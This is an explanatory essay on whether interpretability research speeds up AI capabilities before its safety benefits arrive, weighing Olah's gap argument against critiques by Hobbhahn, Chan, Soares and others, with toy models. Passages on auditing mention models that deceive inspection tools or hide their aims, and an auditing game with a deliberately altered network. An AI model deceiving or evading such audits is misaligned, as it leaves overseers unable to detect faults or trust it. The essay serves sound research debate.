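# Does interpretability research speed up AI capabilities, and would its benefits come first?

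## Interpretability, capabilities and the possible link between them

Interpretability research explains how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Much of it comes from people who want to make AI safer. They reason that engineers can check and correct a system more reliably once they know how it works. The same knowledge might also help someone build a more capable system, and researchers have debated since at least 2019 how much to worry about this.

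Two papers from 2022 illustrate the question of whether interpretability research makes AI safer, more powerful, or both. In March, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how language models copy patterns from earlier in their input. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a small mechanism inside the model finds the earlier "cat" and raises the probability of "sat". They gave safety as a reason for studying this mechanism. Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tested a rival family of language models on tasks that this work had singled out, found that those models failed, and designed a new component that succeeded. A model that combined this component with two standard layers predicted text better than a standard model of about the same size.

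"More powerful" here refers to capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do across tasks in general, as distinct from whether it does what its developers intend.

### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation. The input, such as a picture or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function to the next layer, until the last layer produces an output. Developers start with random weights and run a training procedure that adjusts them, over an enormous number of examples, to make the output less wrong, so nobody writes the weights by hand. Chris Olah, who has led interpretability work at OpenAI and later helped found the AI company Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin in the podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*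 that people cannot write a program that classifies images, but they can train a network that amounts to one.

Activations are the numbers that pass between the layers. Unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations differ with every input, so they record what the network computed for that input. A neuron is a single unit of a layer, with one activation.

A language model is a network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Researchers often evaluate it by its perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if 20 next tokens were equally likely.

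Most large language models are transformers. In a transformer every token has its own list of numbers, or vector, and two sorts of layer alternate. One sort processes each token's vector separately. The other, the attention layer, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and it consists of several attention heads that run side by side with different weights. From the vector of each token *i* a head computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It multiplies the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* up to that point, turns the scores into shares, and outputs the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

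$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

(Most implementations also divide the scores by a constant.) Two properties of this formula matter for the history of interpretability. The shares always add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. The head also compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation required grows with the square of the text's length, which is a major reason people keep looking for a replacement for attention.

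### What interpretability researchers look for

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that a person understands a network if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it. They distinguish several threads of research. Some researchers build models that are simple enough to read from the start, while others trace a particular decision back to parts of the input. Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious, since it aims to find the algorithms that a network has learned and uses across a whole class of problems. These algorithms can be strange. For example, researchers found that a small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which they worked out only after it was trained.

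The basic unit of such an explanation is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. Sometimes one neuron corresponds to one feature. Olah's example from an image model is a neuron that responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow", and the words "lemon" and "banana". But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that his colleagues found the vast majority of neurons in language models respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. This is called superposition. The network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many features.

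Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate the mixture. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that turns a vector of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and active entries in the list, so the network learns to represent each input with only a few entries. People can interpret many of these entries, which are called features. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

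A circuit is a group of features or components whose connections carry out a step of the model's computation. When a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". The copying mechanism in the opening example is also a circuit, made of two attention heads in different layers.

To build a probe, a researcher picks a concept in advance, collects activations from inputs with and without it, and fits a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier is often just a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Probes take little compute and can run while the model is in use. But Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations in the activations, which may not be what causes the model's behaviour.

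These tools can serve capabilities as well as safety. The goals that Sharkey and colleagues list for mechanistic interpretability include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how they will act in unseen situations. The same list includes improving how models are trained and run, and elsewhere the review names better network design as a possible benefit of understanding. Part of the field therefore wants the research to affect capabilities, and it could do so without anyone misusing it.

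### How models get better

Whether interpretability research will speed up capabilities depends on how it compares with other ways to improve models. The most dependable way has been to train a bigger model on more data and with more compute (the amount of calculation). When researchers plot error against model size on logarithmic scales, it falls along what Olah calls a "shockingly straight line." Researchers can make these gains without understanding how the model works inside.

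Developers also change the designs, mostly by trial and error, trying many things and keeping what scores well. Spending figures give an idea of the scale. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% respectively at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, tests of ideas and unreleased models. Not all of that is trial and error on designs, and three companies are a small sample with wide margins of error. Still, OpenAI's total for the year was about $5 billion, and a researcher who hopes to make more progress through understanding is competing with budgets of that size.

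Neural architecture search automates trial and error in designing neural networks. An engineer specifies a space of possible designs (the number of layers, their types and how they connect), and a program proposes candidates, trains or partly trains them, scores them, and uses the scores to propose new ones. The best design found may work well even if no one knows why.

In principled model design, by contrast, which Olah also calls deliberate design, someone would find out why a model succeeds at one thing and fails at another, infer what change would fix the failure, and build that. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reports Olah's comparison with bridges: people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger one, but people who have seen a proper structural analysis will notice when it is missing. *Hungry Hungry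 Hippos* is a modest example of this method. Fu and colleagues identified two missing abilities, recalling earlier tokens and comparing tokens with each other, and added parts that supply them.

Design improvements vary greatly in size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains in training efficiency, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the move from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the transformer. Most of the remainder came from a better balance between model size and amount of data. If progress is that uneven, nearly all of the risk from interpretability research would lie in the rare finding that leads to the next change of architecture, and a record of small effects so far could not rule out such a finding.

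*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposes the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for comparing such different improvements. Researchers apply a change to a model trained with compute *C*, measure its performance, and estimate the compute *C′* that an unchanged model would need to perform as well. The gain is *C′/C*. For example, if the change lets a model trained with 10²⁴ operations match an unchanged model trained with 5 × 10²⁴, the gain is 5.

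Davidson and colleagues devised the measure for improvements that developers make after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, but it also makes sense for a new architecture. The ratio depends heavily on the test. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that had extra training on human examples and preferences, they put the ratio above 3,900 at following instructions but found no gain on many other language benchmarks. A large ratio on one task can therefore come with a small change in general capabilities.

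### Side effects, and which comes first

InstructGPT's kind of training also shows how safety work and capabilities work can overlap. Teaching a model what people prefer is meant to make it behave better, but it may also make it more capable, because people prefer more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this kind of side effect a capabilities externality, meaning a gain in general capabilities from research done for another purpose, here safety. Truthfulness is another of their examples. A model can become more truthful by being more honest or better calibrated (surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones), but also by knowing more.

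They do not claim that capabilities are bad in themselves. More capable systems can avoid some failures, but they can also do more damage. Because the effect is mixed, they want safety research to improve safety by more than ordinary progress would have done anyway. This is differential progress, which is judged by the effect on safety relative to the effect on capabilities. They propose a test in which the researcher measures both the safety goal and something that tracks general capabilities, then checks whether the first improved without the second. In their example, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at flagging unusual inputs, but some methods improve the flagging and leave accuracy about the same.

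The test suits a method that produces a model one can score. It suits interpretability less well, because interpretability often produces knowledge instead. Olsson and colleagues trained models to study them and had no improved model to benchmark, so the measured externality would have been zero on the day they published. Any externality came from another group. Estimating it in advance would have meant guessing what other people would do with the idea and how soon they would have had it without help. The second guess matters as much as the first, because bringing an advance forward by a month has a much smaller effect than bringing the same advance forward by five years.

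The risk also depends on the order in which results arrive. Suppose a line of research will eventually produce both a reliable way to detect deception in a model and a new design worth six months of ordinary progress. If the detector arrives several years before the design, developers can test the stronger models with it from the start. If the design arrives several years earlier, they spend those years with stronger models and no detector. Amodei describes the situation as a race between interpretability and model intelligence. On that view, a contribution to capabilities does the most harm when it comes early.

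There are four main positions in the debate. Olah, who made the gap argument in 2019, accepts that the link exists but thinks principled design lags so far behind training at scale and automated search that interpretability will bring benefits well before it speeds up capabilities. A second view is that interpretability good enough to make models safe would also show people how to make them stronger, so the benefit and the harm would arrive together. Other researchers think the effect on capabilities is too small to matter. Still others would accept some acceleration from interpretability, because they expect models designed from an understanding of how they work to be easier to make safe than models found by trial and error.

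## The argument that interpretability pays off before it speeds up capabilities

Olah's position rests on two arguments that are easy to confuse, though a reader can accept either without the other. The first, a hedge, is that interpretability should do more good than harm whether or not anyone learns to design better models from it. The second, the gap argument, is that the good will come before interpretability speeds up capabilities.

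The hedge is in Hubinger's words. It appears near the end of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a November 2019 post that Hubinger warned was his own interpretation. Olah commented that the post was a pretty accurate description of his views at the time, and he made the gap argument himself in a separate comment.

### The hedge

Hubinger says that interpretability research probably speeds up capabilities, and that Olah agrees this is partly bad. In Olah's view, the most important question is whether principled design can beat automated methods such as neural architecture search.

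If interpretability helps developers build better models than automated methods do, capabilities will speed up, but the whole field will also have a reason to understand the models it builds. Olah expects such a shift to help a great deal with alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. If interpretability doesn't lead to better models, developers will carry on with automated methods and capabilities won't speed up. Interpretability would then lose one of its benefits but keep others, such as auditing, where researchers inspect the inside of a finished model for faults.

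A little algebra shows what the hedge depends on. Let *p* be the probability that principled design wins, *B* the benefit of the field's shift to models it understands, *H* the harm from faster capabilities, and *A* the value of auditing and similar uses, which exist either way. The expected value of the research is

$$A + p\,(B - H)$$

If *B* is larger than *H*, the research is worth doing at any *p*. If *H* is larger, it is worth doing only when *A* exceeds *p*(*H* − *B*). For example, with *A* = 1, *B* = 4 and *H* = 10, *p* would have to be below one in six. So even with the hedge, interpretability research is not always worth doing. The dispute becomes one about the sizes of *B* and *H*, and Hubinger reports only what Olah expects about those.

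The expression also does not include timing. Interpretability could speed up capabilities next month, years before anyone had a working audit, and the hedge would still favour it if the later shift to better-understood models was valuable enough.

### The gap argument

In his comment under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah called the current way of doing machine learning, together with neural architecture search, "formidable competitors" to principled design. He felt that principled design was much less effective and would need lots of progress before it could compete seriously. He therefore believed that interpretability would bring significant returns before it accelerated capabilities, and that some of those returns had already come. But he would be "a bit more cautious" about this kind of argument if it felt as though interpretability were accelerating capabilities "on the present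 margin", meaning that a little more research now would make models a little more capable now.

The comment is only a few sentences long, and it leaves some steps for the reader to fill in. Written out in full, the argument might go like this:

1. Interpretability speeds up capabilities only by making principled design good enough to compete with current methods.
2. Principled design is far behind current methods.
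3. The gap will close slowly, if it closes at all.
4. Some safety uses of interpretability, auditing among them, do not need principled design to be competitive, and they will pay off while the gap is still open.
5. So interpretability will pay off before it speeds up capabilities.

Olah states premise 2 outright, though as an impression rather than a measurement. Premise 3 is a fair reading of "lots of progress". He does not state premises 1 and 4, but the conclusion does not follow without them.

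In the same thread, Olah discussed what the gap looked like in practice with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes distinguished knowing what the weights and activations of a particular trained model are doing from knowing why a certain architecture or training procedure works well. He thought the first was great for safety, while the second did a lot for capabilities and not much for safety. If the two kinds of knowledge were unconnected, interpretability researchers could study trained models without worrying about capabilities.

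Olah replied, however, that many people expect one kind of knowledge to lead to the other, and he explained how it might. A typical machine learning experiment gives the researcher only one or two bits of feedback, because it shows only whether the model's error went up or down. A researcher who understood the resulting model could learn far more from the same experiment. His example was InceptionV1, an image classifier in which the neurons that detect three-dimensional curves and shapes all form in one place. Someone who wanted the model to be better at such shapes might therefore add neurons there.

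But Olah's team had spent a lot of time reaching that "might." Meanwhile, he wrote, somebody else had added a bunch of new layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

Byrnes also expected researchers who understand architectures to overtake automated search even without people like Olah. If he is right, premise 3 is weaker than it looks, and interpretability researchers would be responsible only for closing the gap sooner.

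### How long the gap would stay open

A toy model makes premises 2 and 3 easier to examine. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that principled design needs 1,000 times as much compute as current methods to produce an equally good model, which is a gap of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Both approaches become more efficient every year. If the gap is *G* orders, principled design gains *d* orders a year and current methods gain *m*, the gap closes after

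$$T = \frac{G}{d - m} \quad \text{years, provided } d > m$$

| Current methods gain per year | Principled design gains per year | Gap after three years | Gap closes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders | 1 order | 1.5 orders | 6 years |
| 0.5 orders | 0.6 orders | 2.7 orders | 30 years |
| 0.5 orders | 0.5 orders | 3 orders | never |

How long the thousandfold gap lasts depends on the difference between two rates of progress as well as on the gap's size, so a small change in either rate can move the date it closes by decades. Progress also need not be steady. One interpretability finding as important as the transformer could remove much of the gap at once, and premise 3 assumes that no such finding is close.

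Auditing is useful as soon as it catches a fault that developers would otherwise have missed, and it doesn't have to reach parity first. It can do this even in a model built entirely through scale and trial and error. In the first row of the table, the benefits could therefore start in year zero and the acceleration only in year six.

### Whether auditing can pay early

Hubinger lists auditing as the most important of the ways Olah thought interpretability could help with safety. Olah calls it a mulligan, a golf term for a free second shot. Before release, developers check what a model has learned, and if they find something dangerous, they throw the model away and try again.

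Olah's team measured progress with what they called the auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and must use interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the cases the network gets wrong. Olah hoped people who could reliably win this game would be better at catching real alignment problems later.

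Olah returned to the subject in 2021, in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, and described how interpretability could help even if it mostly failed. Researchers might never understand a powerful system completely, or even the part that would show whether it was manipulating someone, but they could still catch problems with some probability. As systems grew, the number of problems they caught would give society an idea of how risky the next systems were. There was reason to plan for partial success, since Olah guessed that the largest circuit his team had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (weights), when the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

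This supports premise 4, but only for some kinds of benefit. Hubinger notes that the mulligan works as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. Early audits are therefore likely to catch only ordinary faults, such as a model that has learned a poor stand-in for its intended goal. Many safety researchers worry most about a model that hides its aims, and auditing might not help with that even if it came years before principled design.

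Other people in the thread doubted whether partial transparency is worth much. Ben Pace, who worked on the forum, argued that a bit more transparency does not translate into a bit more security. He pointed out that a large program someone else wrote without security in mind is very hard to secure, even if you can read the code. His argument is stronger for intelligent adversaries, who need only one hole, than for accidental faults, where finding half of them lets you remove half of them.

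Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post a year or so later, asked how the auditors had been doing in their game. He thought the main argument against the whole programme was that powerful systems might be impossible to understand. By then, Olah's team had published detailed accounts of parts of an image model, but they had inspected its neurons and weights by hand, and Filan did not expect that to scale.

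Olah had a reason to expect auditing to keep up for a while. He had found clearer concepts inside stronger image models than inside weaker ones; InceptionV1, for instance, was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He guessed that this trend would continue until models reached roughly human level, and that their concepts would then become increasingly alien. Filan objected that a classifier can seem to use a familiar concept while nobody knows how the network constructs it, which makes it hard to reason about with confidence.

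These doubts point to a second gap, between interpretability and the models it has to explain. Amodei described a race between the two, and he thought that AI as a whole was further ahead and moving very fast. Olah's argument compares auditing with principled design, but auditing could arrive well before principled design and still fall further behind the models that developers release. The claim that interpretability pays off before it speeds up capabilities would then be true but not very reassuring.

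### Understanding that narrows the search

Another commenter on the post questioned whether interpretability helps only principled design and not its rival, trial and error. The commenter described machine learning researchers as ranging from theorists, who explain how models work, to experimenters, who try things until the scores go up, with interpretability researchers nearer the theorists. If interpretability researchers published good explanations of the best current models, the immediate result would be a better understanding of those models, which is good for safety. But experimenters would also use the papers to narrow down which architectures and training settings to try. They would then search more efficiently and build stronger models, still largely by trial and error. Researchers would understand the old models well but the new ones poorly, and the commenter was not sure whether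 that was an improvement.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers test 100 ideas a year and 5 of them improve the model. Interpretability findings then let them rule out 40 of the 95 failures before testing. The remaining 60 ideas still include the 5 good ones, so the success rate rises from 5% to 8.3%. With enough similar ideas to test, 100 trials would yield about 8 improvements instead of 5. Developers would get this gain without designing a model from an understanding of how it works, and principled design would be no closer to competing with trial and error.

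Theories that are right about most failures can still help little if they sometimes reject an idea that would have worked. If the same findings also lead developers to discard 2 of the 5 good ideas, 3 good ones remain among 58, a success rate of 5.2%, and nearly all of the advantage is gone.

Combining the two toy models gives an odd result. Suppose that all the yearly gains of current methods come from trials, so that these gains rise in the same proportion, from 0.5 to about 0.83 orders, while principled design still gains one order a year. The gap of three orders then takes 18 years to close instead of six. Interpretability would already be speeding up capabilities, and the gap would be closing more slowly for that reason, so anyone who watched only the gap would wrongly conclude that the danger had receded.

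This contradicts premise 1, because interpretability can speed up capabilities without principled design. The conclusion therefore does not follow, even if premises 2, 3 and 4 are all true. This also weakens the hedge, which allowed for only two outcomes. There is a third, in which automated methods win, capabilities speed up anyway, and the field does not move to models it understands.

A defender of Olah could reply that even in the commenter's story, the understanding of current models comes first, and the experimenters need time to use it. That is true, but the lead might be only months, whereas the original argument seemed to imply a lead of years.

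A better reply is that the effect is small. Olah's experience with InceptionV1 suggests that studying a model closely gives a researcher a few weak hints rather than a list of 40 failures to avoid. If understanding ruled out only 5 of the 95 failures, 100 trials would yield 5.3 gains instead of 5, and nobody would notice the difference. This seems plausible for 2019, but it depends on experimenters learning little from interpretability, so it becomes less true as the research succeeds.

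The defender can also rely on Olah's condition. He said that he would be more cautious if interpretability were accelerating capabilities on the present margin, which covers acceleration by any route, including a narrowed search. On this reading, his position depends less on the gap than on checking for acceleration. That check has to be repeated as the research improves, because the margin in 2026 is different from the margin in 2019.

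However, a narrowed search would be hard to detect. Researchers who build a new component from an interpretability finding usually cite it, but a developer who drops an experiment after reading a paper has nothing to publish. The lack of visible acceleration is therefore decent evidence that principled design has not caught up, and much weaker evidence that nobody is searching more efficiently.

In 2018 Olah asked a number of machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted it to give them actionable steps for improving their models. He concluded that interpretability research would accelerate a lot once it could offer such steps, and that it would then also help capabilities. If he was right, the research would attract the most people just when, by his own condition, he should be more careful.

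### Whether some understanding is worse than none

The commenter worried about experimenters who know enough to build stronger models but not enough to understand them. Raemon, who also commented on the post, had a more drastic version of this worry. Raemon summarised the hedge, correctly according to Hubinger, and called it clever, but distrusted it for that reason. Developers might never be able to reach general intelligence with methods they do not understand, yet be able to reach it with designs they understand moderately well, which might not be reliable enough to be safe. In that case, partial understanding would let them build an unsafe general intelligence that they could not have built without it.

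Hubinger doubted that developers must understand general intelligence to build it, because evolution produced it by blind search and methods that nobody understood were already powerful in 2019. Developers have since got much further with those methods, which supports his view. He allowed that understanding might still make general intelligence much easier to build.

Hubinger also thought that Raemon was using the wrong standard. Safety is a matter of likelihood, so a design should be compared with the opaque system that developers would otherwise build. Hubinger saw many possible paths to artificial general intelligence, some shorter and some safer, and argued that interpretability opens up new ones that are safer and may also be shorter. If the shortest path becomes a safer one, even developers who ignore safety will take it, which he counts as a win. But a shorter path also leaves less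 time for every other kind of safety work, so whether it is a win depends on how much safer the path is.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the hedge sounded clever only to people who sort research into capabilities and alignment. In nearly all of science and engineering, he argued, people make useful things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work and combining them deliberately. Things put together at random fail or have side effects. AI seems to be an exception, where trial and error works, only because outsiders do not see all the attempts that failed. On this view, it is good for people to understand AI better, even if powerful systems arrive sooner as a result.

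Raemon did not think this differed much from their own view. They still gave moderate probability to the idea that some understanding is more dangerous than none, because it may be enough to accomplish some things but not everything else that is needed.

Shah answered that Raemon's argument requires more assumptions than the case for interpretability. Understanding AI systems better directly makes people more likely to build systems that are useful and do what they want. For the danger Raemon describes, there must also be a range of understanding in which people can build capable but unsafe systems, and the field must still be below that range. Shah thought that arguments should lose credibility quickly as they add such assumptions. He added that if the range does lie ahead, people will reach it before they can build anything safe, so Raemon's model leaves no chance of solving alignment.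 The best remaining plans would be to race through the range as fast as possible, or to work in secret until safe designs were ready.

That last argument works only against someone who is certain that the range exists and that entering it is fatal, and Raemon claimed only a moderate probability. People might also get through a dangerous period with limited damage, especially if it is short, and keeping some findings private is not an absurd policy. Shah has a stronger point when he asks for evidence that the range exists and that the field has yet to enter it, because Raemon offered none. Shah also expected his own view to be much less accurate if AI suddenly became far more capable. Ordinary engineering relies on learning from failures, and a sudden jump would leave few chances to do that.

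The disagreement depends on whether developers can already build capable and unsafe systems without understanding them. If they can, as Hubinger's reply suggests, then lack of understanding, the barrier Raemon describes, no longer holds them back. The objection about narrowed search applies either way, because each partial explanation could make the next opaque model a little stronger.

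## The argument that interpretability good enough to help will also raise capabilities

Olah expected auditing to be useful long before principled design could compete. People who reject that ordering focus on the safety benefit they want most, which is being able to tell whether a capable model is deceiving them. If that takes a great deal of understanding, and anyone with that much understanding could also build a better model, then interpretability would no longer be harmless by the time it could provide this benefit.

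Hobbhahn and Chan made this case in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023). Their main concern was what researchers should publish. To answer that, they identified three ways interpretability could raise capabilities. It could provide a direct insight, motivate someone else's insight, or produce tools that speed up development.

### Three routes from understanding to capabilities

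A direct insight would be, for example, finding that a change meant to make a network easier to read also made it work better. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such case. The nearest was SoLU, a change to the simple function inside a network's layers, which made neurons easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers whose opinions they collected, pointed out that most techniques for making networks more interpretable make them perform worse.

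Hobbhahn and Chan gave a breakthrough on superposition as a hypothetical example of a direct insight. It could help researchers read language models and could also lead to an architecture that needs a tenth of the compute. They thought such an architecture was less likely to come from a sparse coding scheme, such as a sparse autoencoder, than from a fundamental insight into transformers.

Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, offer Chinchilla as a real case. Researchers at DeepMind worked out how a model's size should grow with the available compute, and used the answer to train a model that beat its competitors. This shows that a better understanding of models can raise capabilities, but the researchers got theirs by comparing the errors of many trained models, without looking inside any of them, so it is not an example of interpretability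 doing so.

The second route already had examples. Two recent papers on capabilities had cited as a core motivation the work on induction heads, the attention heads that copied "sat" in the opening example. The researchers who wrote the papers confirmed this to Hobbhahn and Chan. Interpretability researchers had described an ability clearly enough for others to notice that a rival design lacked it, which led to the new component in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

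The third route is through tools that help developers find and fix problems sooner. Suppose a company is training a model to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Normally the developers finish a training run, test the model's behaviour and try again if they don't like it. With a reliable probe for ambiguity, they might see early on that the model has learned to ask whenever a request is short, and correct the data without waiting for the run to finish. Hobbhahn and Chan expected better detection of concepts and circuits to shorten this cycle. Some companies now build such tools deliberately. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* lists finding problems in models and tracing them to their source among its aims.

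A debugger of this kind works on any fault, whether it makes the model dangerous or merely less capable. Neel Nanda, another of the researchers they asked, expected that using interpretability to improve training on human preferences would help both alignment and capabilities, but thought it important to practise anyway.

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that most capability advances so far had come from high-level insights combined with trial and error, and that interpreting particular networks had produced very few gains.

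### Why a harmless record might not be reassuring

They then argued that this record should not reassure anyone. They thought interpretability's effect on capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment, because better tools give better insights, which help with both. The lack of capability gains might then mean only that interpretability was too far behind the best models to be useful for anything, which could change once it caught up.

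The claim weakens the argument that, because interpretability has not improved models so far, it will be safe when it succeeds. If its effects on capabilities and safety grow together, small effects on capabilities so far are a sign of small benefits to safety so far, and future success should increase both.

Nanda largely agreed about the facts. He thought interpretability had done little for either alignment or capabilities, mostly because researchers were not very good at it, and he expected real understanding to be valuable for both "in a way that's pretty correlated". But he thought it was much better on balance than most capabilities work, and he wanted a large field that published freely. So a person can accept that the two effects rise together and still support the research, as long as the safety benefit is worth more.

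A researcher identified in the post only as Lucius gave the starkest version. He thought that aligning a model and detecting deception in it would require far more understanding than anyone had. As a rough standard, researchers would probably have to understand language models well enough to write by hand, in the programming language C and without any training, one that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He expected that much insight to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. People had found current architectures mostly by guesswork, and he saw little sign that these were close to the best possible with the available hardware and data.

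Being able to write a program by hand that predicts text as well as GPT-2 is an extreme standard for understanding the model, and nobody can meet it. Someone who could would know what each part of the model contributes, and might well see which parts are wasteful.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, put numbers on a similar standard in a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. For mechanistic interpretability to be an ambitious success, he suggested, an explanation should capture 90% of what training put into the model, so that someone could use it to build a model as good as one trained with 90% of the compute. For a model with a trillion parameters, he expected the explanation to run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Existing explanations fell far short of that standard. When researchers replaced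 part of a model with their explanation of it, the result was typically worse than a much smaller model, even though they had chosen the parts easiest to explain.

Greenblatt's figures support Lucius on how far the field had to go, but they also show that his argument is missing a step. An explanation that captures 90% of a model only gives you a slightly worse copy of it. To get a better model, you also need to find something in those 200,000 pages that can be easily improved. Lucius expects this because guesswork is unlikely to have found the best design. That is sensible, but it doesn't show how easy the improvements would be to find.

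Greenblatt also disagreed that only deep understanding helps. He thought methods that start from a model's overall behaviour or representations, rather than its smallest parts, could be useful without that depth of understanding. If he is right, some safety benefits are possible with much less understanding than Lucius's standard requires.

### One tech tree

A commenter on the post by Hobbhahn and Chan argued that nobody could avoid the problem by choosing the right topics, because the theory of neural networks needed to aim powerful AI at a chosen goal cannot be separated from the theory needed to build it. The commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which applies to both nuclear bombs and reactors. Anyone who understands enough physics to design a reactor knows much of what is needed for a bomb.

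The commenter also suggested that aiming a powerful system is probably harder than creating one. If so, whoever solved alignment would have worked out most of what is needed to build powerful AI, perhaps by accident. Some insights might help alignment a little more than capabilities, or the reverse, but researchers would often learn which ones only years after publication, when others had finished exploiting them.

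The last point matters because Hobbhahn and Chan's advice relies on judging in advance how risky an insight is. They expected foundational insights to be the most dangerous, since these can change architectures or training. They thought probing was less risky, and that finding one more example of a known kind of circuit carried very little risk. Mckernon and Shovelain thought it safer to work out what an AI values than how it plans, because developers who understood its planning could improve it.

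If those judgements are even roughly correct, the effects are correlated but not strictly proportional. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* (2023) argues that each technique shortens the time to powerful AI by some amount and improves the chance of success by some amount, and that the ratio of the two is what matters. A probe that catches deception could have a very good ratio, while a theory of why transformers learn could have a very bad one. The tech-tree argument is still strong against someone who hopes for techniques that don't shorten the time to powerful AI at all, but it is weaker against someone who only wants a better ratio than the rest of the field.

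### Soares on timing

Nate Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) expected that if interpretability ever succeeded enough to change the strategic situation, it would lead to serious capability improvements "before it saves us". He wanted researchers to start working privately before that happened. He still supported interpretability, which he thought was among the best research that many people could work on in small steps, and he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities.

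Soares therefore agreed with Olah that interpretability was not yet speeding up capabilities much and that more of it was welcome. They differed over what would happen later and what counts as a benefit. Olah said that significant returns would come before the acceleration, while Soares was talking about returns large enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Both could be right, as a toy model shows. Suppose a model contains 1,000 mechanisms and researchers come to understand them one at a time in random order. Nineteen contain an ordinary fault that an auditor would want to fix, and nine reveal a way to build a better model. If *K* of *N* mechanisms are of some kind, the first of that kind turns up on average at position

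$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

The first fault thus appears after about 50 mechanisms and the first capability insight after about 100, but ruling out a hidden deceptive mechanism requires examining all 1,000. As Olah said, auditing becomes useful before the capability insights arrive, though those insights still come long before anyone can rule out hidden deception, as Soares said.

The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry is real, because one good idea can improve a model, whereas assurance that nothing is wrong requires understanding almost all of its mechanisms. If researchers can look for deception directly instead of studying mechanisms in random order, though, the safety benefits would come sooner than the toy model implies. Soares guessed at whether capability or safety gains would come first but gave no argument for his guess.

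A commenter on his post suggested that developers might become more interested in interpretability as models get bigger. The commenter had doubted that it would help capabilities, since most advances seemed to come from tinkering with architectures. But bigger models make tinkering more expensive, and developers who can afford fewer trials have more reason to look for ideas elsewhere, with interpretability an obvious place to look.

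### The argument from numbers

An insight that is equally useful for safety and capabilities may still advance capabilities more, because far more people work on them. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that most machine learning researchers do not care about alignment, so most readers of a widely publicised paper will be more interested in making models stronger. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) gives very rough figures of 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment workers.

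The work on capabilities may also be easier. James Payor said in the discussion under Hobbhahn and Chan's post that improving models seemed easier in practice than understanding them, and that it attracted much more attention and money. He admired the research on transformer circuits but thought its publication had probably done harm. Charbel-Raphaël argued that developers have clear measures of capability, such as speed and benchmark scores, but no equally clear measure of safety. A team may therefore never be sure that a new insight makes a model safer, even if it can find out in a week whether the insight makes the model faster.

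Money might also shape the research. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) compares the popularity of interpretability with that of the American space programme, which got so much funding partly because landing a rocket on the moon takes much the same technology as hitting a Soviet city with one. It suggests that AI companies like interpretability because it can reveal inefficiencies inside their models. That is possible, but commenters offered other explanations, such as that the work prepares people for ordinary machine learning jobs and that companies find it easy to evaluate.

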